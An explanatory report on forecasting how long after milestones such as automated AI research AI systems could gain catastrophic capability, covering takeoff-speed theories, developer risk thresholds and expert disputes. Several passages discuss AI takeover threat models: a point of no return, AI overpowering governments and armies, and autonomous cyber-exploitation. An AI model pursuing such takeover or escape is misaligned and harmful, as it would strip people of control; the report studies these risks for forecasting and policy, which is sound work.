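# Forecasting the time from an AI milestone to catastrophic capability

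## What is being forecast, and why the gap matters

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a date for a milestone, such as AI that matches human professionals at most work or AI that takes over AI research and development. In that research and development, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic devise algorithms, write code and run experiments to improve their frontier models, the most capable models of the day. This report is about how long after such a milestone an AI system, acting alone or used by people, would become able to cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

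Call that level of ability catastrophic capability. The interval is then a subtraction:

interval = date of catastrophic capability − date of the milestone

If AI fully automates AI research in March 2030, and an AI system first becomes capable of causing a catastrophe in September 2031, the interval is eighteen months. The interval can also be zero, or negative if the capability comes before the milestone. For example, an AI might be able to help a small group make a pandemic pathogen before any AI can run a research programme by itself. The interval is measured to the date when a catastrophe becomes possible, and the catastrophe itself may come years later or never.

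Forecasters commonly call estimates of the milestone's date "timelines". Most public estimates are timelines, even when they seem to forecast something else. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported two in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) could emerge within one to ten years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. Both estimates count from the present, so neither shows how long the step from human-level AI to dangerous AI would take. West could consistently believe that this step would be short.

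*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, presents a two-by-two matrix of possible futures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, could arrive soon or late, and the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival and a slow transition was the safest combination, partly because fewer chips would be immediately available for AGI to use if it arrived early.

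When a milestone will arrive and how long catastrophic capability will take to follow are separate questions, so news about one may not change the forecast for the other. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his central estimate for one coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he also made his date for catastrophic capability earlier by the same amount, his forecast of the interval between them did not change.

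### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

The idea that the interval after a milestone might be short goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he remarked that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine was "the last invention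 that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. A round of redesign might take a week or ten years, and each round might gain less than the one before. The argument also starts from a machine already better than every human, so it doesn't cover the period between human level and that machine. For that period, Good offered only guesses about cost. Good (1962) supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more. Three years later he guessed that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would be enough for ultraintelligence, which would mean a short delay if money were the only obstacle.

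Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his claim about what would follow such a machine is still untested, because nobody has built one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the gap into a question of its own in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose that people develop a machine of human-level general intelligence: how long until some machine is radically superintelligent? The usual name for this period is takeoff. Bostrom distinguished three speeds, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter-by-chapter reading guide, reports as follows:

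| Takeoff | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

The table rests on a simple ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which Bostrom called optimization power, divided by how strongly the problem resists that effort, which he called recalcitrance. He expected resistance to hold steady or fall as AI reached human level, and effort to rise, first because money and attention would increase and then because the AI would do more of the work itself. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (quoted from his book in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*).

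Grace found the case weak. She pointed out that the effort going into all sorts of projects often rises without any one of them coming to rival the rest of the world in producing its own inputs. Public funding for renewable energy also rose steeply around 1980, but she saw surprisingly little sign of this in the measures of technical progress. That is one technology, and she offered it only as a first example. Still, it is a fair warning that we can't use a ratio with no numbers in it to choose between the rows of the table.

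### Why "fast" and "slow" are poor units

Later writers used Bostrom's terms for takeoff speed but defined them differently. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's table but fast by their definition.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining a slow takeoff by doubling times rather than dates. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, which is about ten years for an economy that grows by 7 per cent a year. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output could therefore grow by about 19 per cent a year for four years, then double in the next year, and the takeoff would still count as slow. In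 an earlier analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo asked whether history contained any fast takeoffs by the same standard, meaning doublings with no earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other case fell somewhere between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, a period for which records are sparse.

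A transition can also be short without being sudden. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI came to see AGI as a process of continuous improvement with no single breakthrough. But continuous improvement can still take AI from harmless to catastrophic in half a year. One participant in the online discussion *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* made this point and leaned towards describing the time between named levels of ability as long or short. A forecast is harder to misread if it gives the number of months between two stated points instead of using an adjective such as "slow".

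A forecast has to state its start and end points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. His takeoff therefore ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson also believed that by his endpoint there would very likely be AI able to disempower humanity permanently. Anyone who accepts that and counts from full automation should expect an interval of zero or less, however long they think superintelligence would take.

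### How forecasters put the uncertainty into numbers

Serious forecasters give a range of possible intervals rather than a single figure, usually marked by percentiles. There is a 10 per cent chance that the true value lies below the 10th percentile, and an even chance that it lies below the median, or 50th percentile. Davidson ran his model many times with different assumptions, and his takeoff lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile, 2.9 at the median and 12.5 at the 90th. He then adjusted the results by eye for what the model leaves out. The median barely changed, to 3 years, but the 10th and 90th percentiles moved to 0.3 and 20 years, a wide range that the median alone doesn't show.

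The median is also easy to confuse with the most likely single value. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained the dates in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI takeoff that he co-wrote with Kokotajlo and others. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved later, but the team still thought the scenario's timing was close to the most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail, its median can be later than its most likely year. If 2028 is the most likely year but enough probability is spread across the 2030s and 2040s, the median falls after 2028.

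Every forecast of an interval is conditional on the milestone that starts it. Davidson's percentiles, for example, leave out the simulated futures in which AI has not automated all tasks by 2100. The overall probability is the chance of reaching the milestone multiplied by the chance that the capability follows. Someone who gives the milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, and catastrophic capability an 80 per cent chance of following within two years if it does, is committed to a 40 per cent chance of both. A forecast can also be conditional on a policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, recommend asking how a forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether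 any decision would change it.

Subtracting one published median from another looks like a shortcut to the interval, and it can go badly wrong. Take three invented futures, each equally likely:

| | Milestone | Catastrophic capability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future B | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Future C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2036 | 1 year |

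The two median dates lie six years apart, but the median interval is one year. In real surveys, differences between the questions also affect the gap between medians. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question asks about economic deployment as well as ability, and even within one definition a change in wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The 69 years between the two medians therefore don't measure how long full automation would take to follow the first milestone.

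### What depends on the interval

Developers need time to test safeguards and then fix them. Suppose they take three months to test a safeguard on a new kind of AI and three more to fix the problems they find. They could complete four rounds in two years, but in four months they could finish one test and no fixes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw another benefit in a longer gap between the milestone and the danger. They argued that safety research is hard to target before the milestone, because nobody yet knows what form the AI will take, and that better-targeted work done during the gap could be several times more valuable. They also thought there could be far more of it, perhaps hundreds of times the earlier total, once society saw the problem as imminent. These multiples are their guesses, but it is hard to dispute that safety research would become more valuable and more plentiful.

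Legislatures and regulators move more slowly than AI laboratories. Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, and concludes that there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Anyone who fears a short interval has a reason to legislate early, because a law already in force at the milestone does not depend on the interval's length. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, CBS News reported.

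The value of a warning sign depends on how much time remains after someone notices it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments set triggers in advance for revising their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. If a trigger goes off at the milestone, the warning time is the interval between the milestone and catastrophic capability, minus the time officials take to notice and act. They also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. An interval of six months could begin and end between two yearly reviews.

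A longer interval has drawbacks as well as benefits. It gives competitors time to catch up with the leading developer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted that as some protection against a single point of failure, though they did not think it clear that many rival AI powers would be better overall. The extra years may also be turbulent. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the prospect of mass unemployment as AI approaches human level at most tasks, with the unrest that has often followed it. Plans for long-term influence that cannot adapt to such conditions are less likely to work.

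The length of the interval also matters for decisions made now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that technical safety researchers may reasonably work as if takeoff will be fast, because in that case little other safety work will get done and early work will matter most. They argued that people choosing a broad strategy should not make the same assumption, since their choices may change how fast takeoff is.

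Some people expect AI to go from the milestone to catastrophic capability within months, while others expect it to take decades. Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone measured from the same milestone to the same danger, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, using the same data and definitions, still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

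## Defining the milestone and the danger

The AI 2027 scenario dates every step, so it can show how much the choice of endpoints changes the interval. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) lists four of those steps. A superhuman coder, which does the coding for AI research as well as the best human engineer but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, arrives in March 2027. A superhuman AI researcher, which does the best human researcher's whole job, also faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, follows in August. A superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human at AI research, arrives in November, and general superintelligence arrives in December. The table gives the interval in months for each choice of milestone and danger.

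| Milestone | Danger: superhuman AI researcher | Danger: superintelligent AI researcher | Danger: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (March) | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (August) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (November) | −3 | 0 | 1 |

All nine figures describe the same future, so one person could report nine months and another minus three even if they agree about everything that will happen.

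Writers also use the same word for different steps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research. By that definition, a superhuman AI researcher is already a superintelligence, so the four-month gap between the two in AI 2027 would not exist.

### The milestones in use

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, which people often read as "human-level". The AI Futures Project uses milestones inside AI companies. Its current wording for the last two rows below comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The right-hand column lists possible evidence relevant to each milestone.

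| Milestone | Definition | What could show that AI has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Trials across all kinds of work, including physical work |
| Davidson's 20 per cent | AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 | Costs and results at firms that hand those tasks to AI |
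| Davidson's 100 per cent | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | The same evidence for every kind of cognitive work |
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Large software projects that AI completes with no human engineer |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Research programmes that AI plans and completes, compared with those of human teams |
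| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Blind comparisons with leading experts in many fields |

Forecasts can use the same label for different milestones. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under the 2023 survey's definition, machines had to do every task, and at lower cost than human workers. AI could meet the older definition years before the newer one, so a forecaster who counts from the older one would report a longer interval to the same danger.

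The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has also changed. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland required the AI to work thirty times faster than the best human researcher and to run in thirty times as many copies as the company had researchers. The 2026 definition sets no multiple for speed or copies, so an AI that matched the best researchers at five times their speed might now qualify, though it would have failed the 2025 definition.

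Davidson's milestones count the tasks that AI could "readily" perform, meaning those that firms could profitably hand to AI with at most about a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not they have done so. Employment figures would therefore lag behind his milestones, perhaps by years.

The AC and SAR definitions depend on a company's choice, but no company is likely to dismiss its whole research staff just to see whether the AI can do their work. So companies look for indirect evidence, some of which is weak. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic's models scored so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between levels of ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its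 own staff.

A scale from the research organisation Epoch AI offers a milestone that is easier to observe. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, and none of the work it measured at AL5. A forecaster could define full automation as AL5 across all measured work. However, a company might keep people involved for safety after AI became able to do the work without them, so AL5 would arrive later than the ability it is meant to mark.

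### The dangers in use

AI developers publish capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that they define in advance and that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical also needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI applies both levels in three areas, and its April 2025 definitions are, in paraphrase:

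| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploits them without human help |
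| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack could do that much economic damage without killing anyone, so a model rated Critical in cybersecurity does not necessarily have catastrophic capability as this report uses the term.

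The Critical level for self-improvement is almost the same as the full automation of AI research, which many forecasters use as their milestone. The interval between the two is therefore about zero by definition, and measuring it doesn't help forecast when AI could do harm.

No OpenAI threshold directly covers the ability to overpower human institutions, meaning to disable or take control of governments, armies and companies that resist. The nearest items in the 2025 framework are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI listed these as research categories, which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking and for which it was still developing tests. Anyone forecasting a takeover must therefore define their own test. They must also specify the defences the AI would face, because the same system might overpower one government and fail against another.

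Superintelligence is a common stand-in for this ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as an AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the median. This definition is probably stricter than necessary. An AI that was brilliant at hacking, strategy and persuasion but ordinary at writing novels would not meet it, but might still be able to take over. If so, using the time to superintelligence would overestimate the time to catastrophic capability.

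### Six clocks

Mowshowitz separates six things that people may have in mind when they ask how long is left:

1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. some effect on the physical world;
3. the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome;
4. AI's takeover of AI research and development, with people functionally out of the loop;
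5. a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge;
6. the death of every human being.

Many forecasts start the interval when AI takes over research. The interval ends when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. The point of no return matters most to anyone planning a response, and it could pass well before an AI takeover of power is visible. It also depends on what people do, and may never come if they keep a dangerous system under control.

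Even a single author's forecast depends on the choice of event. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence, in his broad sense, has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, but says that humanity passing the point of no return that year is a realistic possibility, "although unlikely". He also thinks people would lose control gradually, without one decisive moment. A forecaster can still use the point of no return, but will have to choose an observable event to represent it.

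### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings give dates for two successive levels of one dangerous ability. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched on 5 February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 208 days (about seven months) later.

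Strong test results supported the September rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra, with its production safeguards off, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, scored 78.5 per cent and did not cross the Critical threshold. During testing, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

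February's rating was a precaution: OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but it could not rule that out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. This is sensible safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model, but it does not establish when a model first reached High. The true gap to Critical was shorter than seven months if a later model was the first to reach High, and longer if an earlier model had reached it unnoticed. The card for GPT-5.6 does not resolve this uncertainty, because OpenAI again wrote that it was "treating" the models as High.

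The two dates also rest on different kinds of judgement. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If "could not rule out" is the standard for both the start and the end, the gap is six months. Companies also test a model only once they have built it, so a crossing date can be no more precise than the time between models.

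OpenAI's biology ratings have risen more slowly. The company first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, again as a precaution. Sixteen months later it rated its new GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity but still High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Seven months is therefore a poor general estimate of the time between a developer's first warning level and its second.

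### When the danger comes first

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, neither of which requires the AI to have any skill at AI research. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model at CB-2 could help better-equipped groups make novel weapons with the potential for far more damage than past catastrophes.

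Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help described by CB-1. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Two months later, Anthropic still did not rate Claude fully autonomous in any area of AI research.

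Suppose the 2026 models meet CB-1 when their safeguards are off, and AI fully automates AI research in 2028. For someone who counts CB-1 as catastrophic capability, the interval is minus two years. Someone who counts only CB-2 doesn't know the interval yet, and it could be positive or negative. The two could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about whether the danger has already arrived.

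A risk rating can change when the AI's capability does not, so a forecast of the interval should use tests with the safeguards off. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. The gap made misuse easier without making any model more capable.

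### When the judges disagree

Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as an early warning. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

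METR reviewed that judgement and, in November, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, on her reading of METR's evidence and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

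Part of the dispute may be about dates, because Anthropic made its judgement in August and METR's estimate is for October. The rest depends on what Anthropic meant to count. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's wording as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR's central estimate is right at that threshold if the whole increase in speed counts, but falls short if only the part caused by AI counts, which Lifland and colleagues calculate as a factor of 1.7. However, METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included some AI assistance. The speed-up would be larger than 1.7 if measured against research with no AI help, but nobody has published a figure for how much larger.

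Outsiders cannot settle this for themselves because the public version of the investigation leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, and co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He also promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

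OpenAI also crossed a self-improvement threshold that month, and this time the developer announced it itself, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's central finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold in AI self-improvement, and that its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. OpenAI used five tests, which included diagnosing failed research experiments and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. Astra cut that training time by an average of 42.87 per cent and Sol by an average of 14.59 per cent, according to therandomarchivist, in *2027*.

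These are short, well-specified jobs, so they are much better evidence that the AI is a useful research assistant than that it could run a laboratory. Mowshowitz thought there were too few tests to give a full picture, but that they were good enough alongside the company's experience of using the model internally. The word "externally" also restricts the date to released models, so OpenAI may have had an unreleased model at High before November.

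### Writing a question that someone can answer

The question "How soon after AI automates AI research will it become dangerous?" is too vague for two people to agree on whether an answer is correct. A forecaster can make it checkable by specifying five things.

- Name the system. The general release of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests for attack code, while OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to selected security partners, as Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports. The question should state which version counts, whether unreleased models count, and whether testers switch off the safeguards.
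- Choose an observable test. "AL5 across all measured research" is easier to check than what a company would do if it had to choose between its staff and its AI.
- Say who judges. A developer sees the most evidence but has an interest in the result. An outside evaluator is more independent and may see less.
- Set dates. The milestone needs a deadline, and so does the danger. The question should also specify whether the clock runs from the day of the test or the day of the announcement.
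- Fix the policy. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The threshold's wording needs fixing as well. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a laboratory whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it.

The question would be better worded as "Suppose Anthropic reports before 1 January 2030 that AI works at AL5 across all the AI research the company measures, and no government has halted frontier training. How many months before or after that report will the UK's AI Security Institute first publish a finding that a model from any developer, tested with its safeguards off, meets the CB-2 definition Anthropic had in force on 1 January 2027? If the institute has published no such finding by 1 January 2040, the answer is 'not by 2040'."

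## Deciding whether the remaining steps are engineering or science

After choosing a milestone and a danger, a forecaster needs to list the steps between them and ask whether anyone knows how to do each one. A step is engineering if people already have a method that works, so its timing depends on effort, money and scale. If the step still needs a new idea, it is science and can't be scheduled. Building a data centre ten times the size of the last one is engineering because the company knows what to order, and the completion date depends on chips, power and builders. Getting an AI system to keep learning after its release is closer to science. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said nobody had solved it yet.

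A science step may be quick, since the missing idea may turn up next month, but it may also take thirty years. A forecaster can add up the tasks in an engineering step and get a date that might be wrong by months, but the best available figure for a science step is a rate, such as a one-in-ten chance each year, and even that is mostly guesswork.

### Signs for sorting a step

A working prototype is the strongest sign that the remaining steps are engineering. If a small or unreliable version already exists, the remaining work is to make it bigger, cheaper or more dependable. That can still take a long time, as it has with self-driving cars.

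A scaling relation, which is a measured rule linking inputs to outputs, also points towards engineering. In pre-training, where a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, its prediction error falls by a regular amount as developers add data, computing power and size. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published by Patel, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence said such a recipe appeals to companies because they know they will get something for their money, which they don't know when they pay for research. Patel said he knew of no equally clean relation for the newer method of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward it for success. Even a clean relation predicts only the measured quantity, so nobody can tell from a forecast of prediction error at what point a model will become able to design a pathogen.

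Broad agreement among researchers about what to try next also suggests that a method exists. Agreement about the problem is weaker evidence, and AI researchers in 2026 agree more about the problem than the solution. For example, Hassabis and Sutskever both want systems that learn continually. Hassabis hopes to combine today's large models with techniques from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, while Sutskever has a different idea that he won't describe in public.

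A team's record of meeting or missing its deadlines is also evidence, since a team that keeps meeting them probably understands its task. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and in August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the then unreleased Astra model as that intern, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). This is some evidence that the remaining steps are engineering, but OpenAI both defined the target and judged whether it had met it.

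Forecasts that miss in either direction suggest that nobody knew how long the remaining steps would take. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a 1903 *New York Times* article that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away. The newspaper based its guess on how slowly birds evolved. The Wright brothers, who had been testing gliders, flew about two months later.

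### Whether AI researchers think an idea is missing

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). Taken literally, this means the remaining work was engineering. He later told *Forbes* that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then withdrew that and said it would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but no big one (*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Even medium-sized breakthroughs require ideas that nobody has had yet, but if many are needed and each can be found in several ways, the total time may be fairly predictable, because early and late discoveries partly cancel out.

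Altman's claim is also hard to test. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If AGI has no fixed test, no result can show that OpenAI didn't know how to build it. Altman was more specific about abilities in September 2025, when he told *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025).

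Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more fully that the remaining steps are engineering in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted the factors of ten by which developers had increased computing power and made their algorithms more efficient, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and projected these trends forward. He concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was strikingly plausible by 2027. His definite date makes his argument easier to check than Altman's. The results so far are encouraging for his forecast but incomplete. By August 2026, AI was mostly doing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but people were still supervising it.

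Sutskever thinks something basic is missing. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". His evidence is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He also described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in five to twenty years.

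That range is very wide, as we should expect from someone who thinks the step is science. Sutskever had not always emphasised the need for ideas. An earlier interview by Patel, from when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, has a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated".

Three days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. The progress of 2026 therefore does not refute him, though it does count against anyone who thought he meant that progress would stall. In December 2026 Altman said that models had gone within the year from helping with code to building whole applications, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). A better test of Sutskever's view would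 be to give a model an unfamiliar job and a few weeks of ordinary supervision, then compare its progress with a new employee's.

Hassabis has changed his dates for AGI much more than his account of what is missing. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away and thought, if pushed, that it would need one or two more big breakthroughs. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives his February estimate as five to eight years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), lists his later estimates: very likely within five years as of April, three to five years as of June, and two to three as of October. In April he also named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which sounds more like an engineering problem.

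Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* links Hassabis's October estimate partly to progress with AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. But in April, he had still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He may since have become more hopeful about finding the ideas needed to solve them, or come to think that existing methods would get closer to human-level AI without those ideas. Tom's Guide also reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention, so his October estimate may be less neutral than it looks.

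Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, doesn't fully fit either side, because he expects the remaining work to be engineering but to take a long time. In an October 2025 interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described the remaining problems as difficult but tractable. He reasoned partly from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. A car that drives correctly 90 per cent of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about as much work as getting to 90, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes as much again. By February 2026 he thought that coding agents had started to work properly only the previous December. That is substantial progress on one of the problems he described, but others remain, including continual learning.

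Karpathy's argument about reliability is stronger for products than for attacks. A taxi service can't accept one crash in every ten journeys, but an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, so a prototype that usually fails can already be dangerous.

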